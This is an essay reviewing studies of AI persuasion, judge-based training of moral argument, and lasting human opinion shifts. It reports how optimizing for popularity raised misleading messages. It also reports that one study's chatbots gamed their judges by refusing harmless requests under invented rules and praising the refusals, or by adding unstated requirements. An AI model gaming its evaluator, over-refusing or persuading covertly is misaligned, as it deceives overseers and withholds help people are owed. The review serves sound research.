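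El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience rather than approval. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. They then trained the model to imitate the version most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments on both versions.

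El and Zou had GPT-4o check whether the messages misstated the facts in the original text. The table gives their results for the second method. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Share of misleading messages before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
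| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, the win rate and the share of misleading messages both rose. Most of the increases in misleading messages were about one percentage point or less, though some were large in relative terms, and the share of misleading posts by Qwen almost tripled. In the sixth row, misleading posts by Llama became less common while its win rate rose. The pattern looks more consistent in the abstract because the gain and the harm it reports for sales, and likewise for elections, come from different trained models. Selection was also very light, since the models learned from the better of two messages in a single pass through the data.

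The simulated audience predicted real people's preferences in the one case that El and Zou tested. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated figure. This result is relevant to the charity's plan, which relies on a simulated donor.

El and Zou counted false messages, while Wen and colleagues measured whether people believed wrong answers. Only Wen and colleagues compared the proxy with a reward for truth, so their evidence about cause is stronger. *Moloch's Bargain* shows that even mild training for popularity can raise the number of false statements, but doesn't always do so.

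### When an opponent can answer

One study appears to point the other way. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the same collection of passages and questions as Wen and colleagues, but had two copies of a language model debate which of two answers was right. Both debaters could read the passage, while the judge, another language model, saw only the debate.

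The DebateQD method leaves the model unchanged and searches for better prompts. It starts with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts compete in a tournament and receive ratings like those of chess players. The method drops the lower-rated half, a language model writes variations on the rest, and the process repeats for 20 generations. One of the seven families contains deliberately bad prompts and serves as a control, and there the method drops the best prompts instead.

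Reedi and colleagues ran this search with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt gained points by winning debates, whichever answer it had to defend. Under the truth goal, pairs of prompts gained points together when the judge picked the right answer. They then tested the best prompts on new questions and compared the judge's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the questions used in the search.

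The gap between the judge's accuracy on the search questions and on new questions was smaller under the persuasion goal in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 13.94%. "Generalization" in the paper's title refers to this gap. The judge's accuracy on new questions under the persuasion goal often matched or exceeded its accuracy under the truth goal. Part of the explanation for the smaller gap is that prompts selected for truth did better on the search questions, so their accuracy had more room to drop on new ones. Some combinations also used only three or five questions, and results from so few are unreliable.

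The result doesn't contradict the experiments on lone persuaders, because the judge in a debate faces a different problem. In the notation of the mathematical model, the judge's choice depends on the difference between the scores of the two cases,

S_right − S_wrong = (Q_right − Q_wrong) + (E_right − E_wrong).

Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between identical copies of a model, given the same prompt. If both copies use the same tricks about equally well, the second bracket is close to zero, and the outcome depends on the quality of the two cases. When only one side argues, as in the charity's letter, nothing offsets the letter's E.

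The debate rules also limited each argument to 150 words and each debate to 600, so debaters couldn't win by piling up claims, the method that had helped the political persuaders most. An opponent who had read the same passage could point out an invented quotation. The human readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the passage and still made mistakes, because three minutes wasn't enough to check it and nobody was arguing for the other answer.

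There are signs that this method could still favor persuasive prompts that don't lead the judge to the truth. Across all the prompts from one run, ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy, but those prompts included a deliberately bad family, and the correlation may be much weaker among the best prompts. In another run, prompts based on rationality led for most of the search, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimize for persuasion alone, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

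## What training for moral argument does

In the experiments with political claims, trials and reading passages, researchers could count errors because they could check what was true independently of the arguments. Wen and colleagues could even repair the training by rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones. According to premise 4, few such independent checks exist for moral questions, so training could make a model's moral arguments worse without anyone noticing.

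### Why moral questions have no answer key

Suppose the charity wants to reward its model only when a letter reaches the right conclusion about the duty to give. It would need a list of right conclusions, but nobody has one that both sides of the dispute accept, and no later event will show which conclusions are right. The only feedback left is whether people or models find a letter convincing or well argued, so the charity would be training its model on the same reactions that the model is learning to produce.

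The "correct" answers in researchers' sets of moral questions record what people agree on. The labels in ETHICS, a widely used set, come from crowd workers. In one pair of its questions, the narrator paints a room red with Alex's favourite paint or with Alex's blood, and it is obvious which is wrong. Other labels are more debatable. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, discuss a hotel guest who claims to deserve a new room because the first one had a bug in it. The label is "reasonable", but GPT-4 answered "unreasonable". They point out that GPT-4 may be right if the bug was a housefly, and wrong if it was a bed bug. Training a model to match such labels teaches it what most crowd workers would say, which does not help with questions that divide thoughtful people.

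Some tests don't require an answer key. For example, if a model changes its verdict when someone lists the same two options in the opposite order, that verdict doesn't depend only on the reasons. But a model that gives the same bad answer every time still passes this test.

### Rewarding a model for arguing well

If selecting for persuasiveness is the problem, one remedy is to rate the quality of moral arguments and train a model on the ratings. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model that argued better would also make better moral judgments.

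They took their dilemmas from four novels, *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, found 185 candidates and translated each into logic, as a situation P and two duties D₁ and D₂. A program that solves logical constraints then checked that

P ∧ D₁ is possible, P ∧ D₂ is possible, and P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is impossible.

The check kept only situations in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. For example, a man with no money and no legal way to get food can steal bread for his sister's starving child or obey the law. The check removed cases with an easy compromise and left 156 dilemmas. If those cases had stayed in, a model could have learned to recommend a compromise every time.

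The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical theories (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. A smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt. Each answer had to resolve the dilemma using the assigned theory and recommend a course of action.

The small model then judged its own answers. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per prompt. Each time, it reasoned through the fifteen dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy and named a winner for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall winner counted towards the reward. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

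A statistical model turned these results into a strength s for each answer. The training signal for answer i was

rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.3 · zᵢ and Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average r of the other seven answers),

where z is the answer's length relative to the group, in standard deviations. Training made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

This signal only compares the eight answers with one another. The eight values of A always add up to zero, so the average reward can't rise when the answers improve or fall when they get worse. A flaw that all eight answers share also goes unpenalized. The researchers saw this with length. The answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, despite the penalty for being longer than the others. A bad moral premise that all eight answers took from the prompt would go unpenalized in the same way.

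Before relying on the judge, the researchers compared it with people on 15,000 pairs from the crowd-rated arguments that Gretz and colleagues collected. For about two thirds of the pairs, the judge gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, and in 78.5% of these it chose the argument that people had rated higher. Its accuracy was 93.3% where the human ratings differed most, but where they were close it was 55.0%, barely better than guessing. The ratings lean somewhat towards persuasiveness, so agreeing with them doesn't show that the judge measures quality alone.

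### More decisive answers, no better judgment

Training changed the model's style. The model used "must" and "should" between 24% and 49% more often on its second pass through the prompts than on its first, depending on the assigned theory. About a quarter of the overall rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the longer answers. "Because" and "though" became rarer, while words such as "thus" became more common. In an early answer about the death penalty, the model explained that a person has unconditional worth because she is a rational agent, whereas in a late one it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality". Of the features that changed consistently, "must" and "should" had the strongest link to the reward.

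The new style was much the same under all five theories. In answers to Kantian prompts, Kantian vocabulary even fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. The model had therefore learned a way of delivering verdicts rather than a moral doctrine. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so the model hadn't simply become dogmatic.

The researchers then tested the model on three sets of moral questions that it had not trained on. MoralChoice contains dilemmas with two options, and the researchers counted how often the model's verdict changed when the options swapped places. ELEPHANT contains requests for advice from people in everyday conflicts. It measures moral sycophancy by presenting each conflict once from each side and counting how often the model sides with whoever is describing it. It also measures framing acceptance, which is how often a reply adopts the writer's description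 of the problem without questioning it. For instance, a reply might advise a woman on how to collect a debt from her brother without asking whether he ever agreed to repay the money. MORABLES asks which of five morals fits a fable.

The table also gives results for prompting with four worked examples instead of training. The researchers either chose the examples to discourage the faults they were measuring or picked them at random.

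| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples, no training | Four random examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with the order of the options (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
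| Correct morals for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test | no comparable test |

Training halved the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, and the model gave much more direct advice. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, accepted the writer's framing more often, and chose the right moral for fewer fables. Someone who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that its moral judgment had improved.

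The losses are small, at 2.3 percentage points for framing and 3.1 for fables, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures. The fables come closest to having correct answers, but finding a fable's moral is partly reading comprehension, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse moral judgment. No person read the model's arguments to judge whether they were convincing or good. The experiment shows that training on quality ratings can make a model sound surer without improving its judgment, but it doesn't show how much excess persuasiveness the training added or whether the arguments would have changed anyone's mind.

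### Optimization or a weak judge

The researchers can't tell whether these changes came from optimization or from using a small model that judged its own answers. A judge's random mistakes mostly slow training, because they push the answers in no particular direction, but a consistent preference pushes every answer the same way.

The small judge left 33.5% of the crowd-rated pairs undecided before training and 47.3% afterwards, so it became less reliable as a judge even though its advice became more decisive. It also steadily rewarded "must" and "should", which looks like a bias toward that style. A larger judge would fix the indecision more surely than the bias. Gemma-4 31B left only 10.7% of pairs undecided, but on the pairs it decided, it agreed with people only slightly more often than the small judge (80.4% against 78.5%). The researchers never trained a model against this larger judge,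 so nobody knows whether it would have rewarded the same style.

The two right-hand columns of the table show that four examples made the untrained model more decisive than training did, and also far more willing to accept the writer's framing. A model can therefore become both decisive and easily led without optimization. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict reasons from the premises in the prompt because that is easiest. If so, the rise in framing acceptance is better evidence about the effects of demanding verdicts than about selection pressure.

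This comparison has a weakness too, because a small model judged which replies had accepted the framing. It flagged 5.2% of the untrained model's replies, while the larger Gemma-4 31B flagged 54.3%. Both flagged a larger share after training, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Gemma-4 31B didn't check the replies that followed the worked examples.

Two further training runs narrow the possible explanations a little. In the main run, the reward acted only on the model's visible answers, not on its private reasoning beforehand. When the researchers applied the reward to both, the model lost less accuracy on the fables than in the main run but accepted the writer's framing more often, by 5.8 points. When they replaced the novels with dilemmas that a model had made up, most of the new style still appeared, so the shift in style came from the reward and not from nineteenth-century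 prose. Both versions were also slightly more sycophantic than the main one.

The formal check on the dilemmas proved that two duties conflict, but its logic couldn't express that one duty outweighs the other, for example that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise. That left the judge to decide which duty mattered more, which was the decisive moral question.

### When a stronger judge also fails

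To separate the effects of optimization from those of a weak judge, researchers would need to train models against judges of different strengths and measure the results by a standard not used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, did this for ordinary chatbot requests, such as writing an essay, which also have no answer key.

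The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth. It scored replies from 0 to 9, and smaller models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores. The researchers then used these smaller models as judges to train three chatbots by reinforcement learning. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

All the chatbots eventually earned nearly perfect scores from the judges that trained them. With judges that scored immediately, the large model's ratings rose and then collapsed, as Goodhart's law predicts. A bigger judge of this kind raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a checklist that the large model wrote for each request didn't prevent it either.

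Testing a judge on ordinary replies before training did not reveal whether chatbots would learn to exploit it. The scores of the judge with the checklist agreed closely with the large model's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), but the chatbots still learned to exploit it. A judge with 4 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring agreed less closely (0.86), yet the chatbots it trained kept earning higher scores from the large model. In the DeepMind experiment, the evidence for the judge was its agreement with people on arguments that nobody had optimized, which doesn't show how it will behave once a model starts training against it.

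The reasoning judges' success was also an illusion. Liu and colleagues read 100 replies by the chatbot that gained the most and found that it was refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. The large model gave such replies high scores. Rewriting its instructions to warn it about the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. As the judge in a public creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the small chatbot's replies to a stronger model's about 90% of the time.

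Another experiment in the paper is relevant to tournaments like the one at DeepMind. Liu and colleagues also trained a chatbot with a judge that compared replies in pairs. This chatbot too learned to deceive the judge, by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own reply met.

The parallel with moral argument is imperfect. These chatbots were small, people never served as judges, and the chatbots built on the other two starting models did less well in the public test. But the study shows that improving the judge can hide the failure instead of removing it. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only because a refusal to write an essay is clearly a bad response. If a model learned to exploit its judge while arguing about the duty to give, its output would still look like an argument, and a human reader would have no such obvious sign of a problem.

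### Whether models can tell good moral pressure from bad

Better judges would need to respond to moral considerations according to their merit. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested a basic part of this ability by pushing models towards better and worse answers. They gave nine models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, each with two options, A and B.

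The researchers recorded each model's first answer, then asked again with a note before the question. The note claimed, without giving reasons, either that experts endorsed one option or that most people had chosen it. The researchers varied the note's strength across three levels and whether it recommended the labelled answer or the other one. With three versions of the general instructions, this produced 972,000 responses.

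Their main measure was

A = (share of wrong first answers that a helpful note corrected) / (share of right first answers that a misleading note overturned).

A model that yields mainly when it is wrong has an A well above 1, and a model that yields regardless has an A of about 1. With the strongest notes and ordinary instructions, the averages across the nine models were:

| Questions | Right before any note | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Average A |
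|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

GPT-4o accepted 20.9% of factual corrections and 6.4% of factual errors. On moral questions, it accepted 15.3% of corrections and 13.1% of errors. Better performance on factual questions was associated with a higher factual A, but not with a higher moral A. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are insensitive to the direction of moral pressure.

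The first column weakens this conclusion considerably. The models' first answers to the moral questions matched the labels only half the time, no better than chance. Both rates in the formula measure how often a model switches from its first answer when a note recommends the other one. The two groups of questions differ only in whether that first answer matched the label. If the matches were due to chance, both groups would contain similar questions, and A would be near 1 however well the model could reason about morality.

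Models normally do much better than chance on questions like these. Rodionov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 96% of single justice questions and 92.5% of deontology questions (about duties and excuses), though their samples were small and their prompts more helpful. On the commonsense questions in *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, GPT-4o scored 94.3% after seeing eight examples. In Kim and Flanigan's test, GPT-4o scored 48.6%, and the smallest of the nine models scored highest, at 53.4%. Something may have gone wrong in turning the questions into a choice between A and B. Wording can matter a lot. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, GPT-4's accuracy on long stories rose from 60% to 78% when they asked whether the author had done the right thing instead of whether he was an "asshole".

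To test other explanations, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer, and the moral A was 0.94. This rules out disagreement among the models as the explanation, but not a mismatch between the questions and the labels, because models can agree with one another and still be at chance. The factual result also varied across models, and three of the nine had a factual A below 1. The difference between factual and moral questions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

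A second finding doesn't depend on the labels. When Kim and Flanigan told the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering moral questions, the models followed the notes more often in both directions, about 51% of the time instead of 37%. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions cut both rates to about 17%. Neither instruction changed the moral A by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had a model classify 500 samples of written reasoning from cases where a misleading note had worked. In 82% of the moral cases, the note's claim had shaped the reasoning itself. For instance, the reasoning used the observation that many people do something as grounds for thinking it acceptable. Explicit reasoning, which Dai's commenter hoped would catch errors of intuition, gave the notes another way to influence the answers.

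The notes contained no arguments, so the experiment tested deference more than persuasion. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested the effect of arguments. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for their positions on 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then showed each model arguments for other positions, one in each trial. The models closed 30% to 50% of the distance when the argument was for a position one or two steps from their own, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more steps away. In 157 trials with these more distant positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never became more likely to give the exact answer the argument supported, though its answers moved in that direction.

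To check whether distant positions simply had worse arguments, Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate every argument for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with its conclusion. The estimated effect of distance changed by only 3% to 19% after they controlled for these ratings, length and emotional tone. But the ratings didn't measure whether the reasons supported the conclusion, and Zahraei and colleagues found that a model's ratings of moral arguments reflect its own biases. On a small set of factual questions, three of the four models Wang and Koch tested showed no reliable effect of distance.

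A model like this would be a poor judge for the charity, though not because it is gullible. If one letter asked for 2% of the donor's income and another asked for 10%, the model might prefer whichever was closer to its own view, and training would then favour conclusions that the judge already half accepts. Each trial in this experiment contained at most one argument, so the results don't show whether a series of small steps could lead a model to a conclusion that it would reject if the whole case were presented at once.

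## What the argument predicts for people's moral views

We learn little about what the donor would do from a language model that changes its verdict after reading an argument. The numbered argument is about people, so it should lead to predictions about people that an experiment could contradict. Five predictions follow fairly directly.

- If much of an argument's force comes from something other than its reasons, a persuader should be able to move people towards a moral conclusion or away from it with similar force.
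- People's views should end up closer to whatever the persuader's operator wants them to believe.
- Because few events expose a moral mistake, a shift should last whether or not good reasons caused it.
- People who are unsure about a moral question should move more than people who are sure.
- The shifts should grow as developers select or train more strongly for persuasion.

A result that contradicted one of these predictions would weaken the argument more than a matching result would support it, because careful reasoners would also behave in some of the predicted ways. For example, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move someone from 50% to 80% confidence, but someone who starts at 95% only to about 99%. Unsure people should therefore move more even if they respond only to good reasons. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to score each argument's quality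 separately from its persuasive effect. None of the three teams whose experiments are most relevant to these predictions did so.

### Models that argue for duty or for consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o reason from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and another from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

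Counting how often people accept a harmful act would mix up two attitudes. Someone who refuses to torture a suspect may care a great deal about not doing harm, or may care little about the lives at stake. The researchers separated these with a method called *process dissociation*, which uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a large benefit, such as preventing a bombing. In the other ten, a similar act achieves much less. Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefit is large, and R₂ the share when it is small. Then

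U = R₂ − R₁ and D = R₁ / (1 − U),

where U measures concern for consequences and D measures refusal to do harm. Suppose a woman rejects 9 of the 10 acts with small benefits and 6 of the 10 with large ones. Her U is 0.3 and her D is about 0.86. If she later rejects only 3 of the acts with large benefits, her U doubles to 0.6 while her D falls only to 0.75, so the method attributes most of the change to a greater concern for consequences.

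The table gives average scores from the first experiment on a standardized scale, where 0 is roughly the average and a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| Model's outlook | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Refusal to do harm | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Concern for consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Refusal to do harm | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
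| Utilitarian | Concern for consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The deontological model raised people's deontological scores by 0.83, and the utilitarian model raised their utilitarian scores by 0.84. The researchers assigned people to the models at random, so their instructions to the models caused the difference between the groups. This fits the predictions about direction and about the operator. But philosophers have defended both outlooks for centuries, and people who responded only to good reasons might also have found the two cases about equally strong. A harder test would have one model defend a view that almost nobody accepts on reflection, such as that the suffering of left-handed people doesn't matter.

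The second experiment, with 274 American participants, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model. Relative to that group, the deontological model raised refusal to do harm by 0.63 and lowered concern for consequences by 0.60. The utilitarian model raised concern for consequences by 0.61 but had no detectable effect on refusal to do harm.

Participants then rated 11 proposed laws, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The models had argued only about the dilemmas, not these laws. The deontological model had made participants more likely to refuse to do harm, and a statistical analysis linked this increase to a lower willingness to vote for all 11 proposals, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The proposals don't share a political direction. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are more worried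 about doing wrong prefer to leave existing rules alone. They found no such effect for the utilitarian model.

These figures estimate one way the model could have affected people's votes, not the overall change in support, and they assume that refusal to do harm causes opposition to the laws. If that assumption is right, an operator could change people's opinion of a law without mentioning it, and there would be no argument about that law for anyone to answer.

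### Moving the same person in both directions

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could shift the same people's moral ratings in both directions. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four rounds the chatbot talked about a neutral subject such as cats and dogs. In the other four it discussed the act, with instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 without revealing that aim.

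Forty-seven people completed a follow-up two weeks later. Their ratings of the acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them had also rated at least one act below 5, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 at the follow-up. The same people had become more lenient about some acts and stricter about others within an hour, while their ratings barely changed after neutral conversations.

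The rise was larger than the fall, but the design can't show whether people are easier to persuade towards strictness than leniency, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings also tend to move back towards the middle when people rate something a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that started on the same side of the scale but that the chatbot didn't discuss. Ratings of those acts had not moved right after the conversations, so the chatbot probably caused the immediate shifts, although the evidence for the shift towards leniency only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

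The check is less reassuring about the two weeks that followed. By then, the high ratings that nobody had argued about had also fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them had narrowed. The check doesn't directly compare people's first ratings with their last ones, which would show how much of the effect survived. The researchers write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

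Some of the change in people's judgments may also have been an improvement. The chatbot had instructions to raise considerations such as irreversible harm and the duties of a person's role or, when it argued for leniency, situational pressure and whether the damage could be undone. Someone who judged the manager in a few seconds should probably shift a little after hearing the other side. The researchers picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle on average, with considerable disagreement, so there was plenty to say on both sides.

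Participants rated the chatbot that changed their judgments about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, although they didn't ask participants whether they had noticed it. But the chatbot had little effect on how severely participants thought each wrongdoer deserved to be punished, and no lasting effect toward leniency.

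### Selecting stronger persuaders

Neither team varied how strongly it had optimized its chatbots. The best evidence on what stronger persuaders can do comes from the four experiments that Clark summarised in his newsletter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports them in full. In three of them, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was human or AI. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

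| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) | How much further AI systems moved people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament for crowd workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

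The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, the best was still 4 points behind the AI systems.

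The fourth experiment comes closest to the charity's letter. Each of 2,888 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 fundraisers or, in the control group, with a model that discussed something else. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, for which the fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. People can give without changing their view of what they owe, so the result concerns moral behaviour more than moral belief. Deciding what to do with £1 is also a much smaller choice than giving away a tenth of one's income.

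Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI systems were more persuasive. The systems wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

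These findings support the prediction about optimization only indirectly. The AI systems followed a strategy that was the most persuasive of several in earlier experiments, which is a small amount of selection. The tournament is a clearer case, since it picked 87 of 1,154 persuaders by their results. They did 2.5 points better than random crowd workers, but they also had more practice and pay. Within a group, the persuaders' true abilities seem to have differed by less than a point, so picking the top tenth would by itself have added little more than a point. Selecting replies with a reward model, as in the earlier British experiments, added about two points for the open models. But all of this concerns policy, and none of these teams selected moral arguments by their effect on people and measured whether stronger selection changed more minds.

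Producing more claims may also help a model less on moral questions. A model can produce 37 checkable claims about housing policy in 15 minutes, but the case that the donor owes strangers a tenth of her income rests on a few facts and a principle. Lyu and colleagues' models shifted people's views with arguments about imaginary dilemmas, where there was nothing to look up. So moral persuasion doesn't require facts, but it isn't clear whether a faster model would have shifted people's views further.

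### What is left after some months

Two weeks after participants talked with Lyu and colleagues' models, about 72% of the shift towards deontology and 81% of the shift towards utilitarianism remained. We would expect this if nothing corrects a mistaken moral view. But participants were judging the same dilemmas for the third time, and some may have remembered their answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, asking 2,782 people to rate the proposals again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders detectably increased the share people gave from a new £1 bonus.

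Premise 4 suggests that a mistake lasts because no event exposes it. No event exposed mistakes on these questions either, yet most of the change in opinion disappeared, presumably because people forgot the arguments or went back to the company and habits that had produced their old views. Changes produced by good arguments would fade in the same way, so the fading doesn't favour the truth. But it does mean that one conversation, however well optimized, usually leaves people close to their original views. The policy experiments tested opinions about particular proposals rather than moral outlooks, so moral shifts could be more durable. None of these experiments followed people for more than two weeks.

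Psychologists have found that people keep a new attitude longer if they thought carefully when they formed it. The AI systems sent long messages quickly, so their readers had less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effects of such messages might therefore have faded faster than the effects of human persuasion. In fact, 14% of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. Perhaps people did engage with the AI systems' reasons, but what remains of a larger effect may also be easier to measure.

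The evidence that shifts in people's views don't track good reasons comes from the accuracy of claims, the only part of quality that researchers measured independently in these studies. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. People rated the AI systems' arguments as stronger than those of the professional fundraisers, but someone who has just changed her mind is likely to rate the argument that changed it highly. A direct test would use moral arguments with a known flaw. Researchers could give some people the letter that uses "harm" in two senses and others a version that uses it in one, and see whether the first group's views change less.

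### Who settles values when persuaders compete

If views follow the operator, it matters who the operators are. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their users intend, distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, by thinking, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, winning elections, advertising and fighting wars. Christiano worries that AI will speed up competition so much that it will determine people's values instead of deliberation, and that people will adopt whichever ideologies spread best rather than views they really believe. He hopes that AI systems that serve their users faithfully could do the competing, so that people can think at their own pace.

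Persuasion undermines this division. People need to talk with others to find out what they think and to reach agreements, but these conversations also give each side a reason to filter what it says, play on the other's fears, and try to become cleverer faster than the other. Christiano suggests that people could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree not to use certain kinds of manipulation, but he has no clean solution. He doesn't think that building faithful AI systems provides one, since such a system would also write propaganda for its user.

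The persuasion experiments partly support this worry. If each operator can move people about equally far in the direction it chooses, the balance of moral opinion will depend partly on who can pay for the most conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that highly persuasive AI could strengthen governments, companies and campaigns that already have money. They add that power could instead shift to AI developers, who decide which positions their models argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

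Wei Dai, whose 2018 post began this discussion, is more pessimistic than Christiano. He asks whether competition is the only reason people have reasoned as well as they have, since societies often adopted better habits of thought to keep up with their rivals. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check, because communities with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose. He guesses that bad deliberation might cost about a fifth of the future's potential value, while Dai thinks the loss could easily exceed half. Both estimates are only judgments. Competition is a better check on beliefs about the world, such as those about metallurgy, than on moral views, because a community that is wrong about what it owes to strangers may still win its wars.

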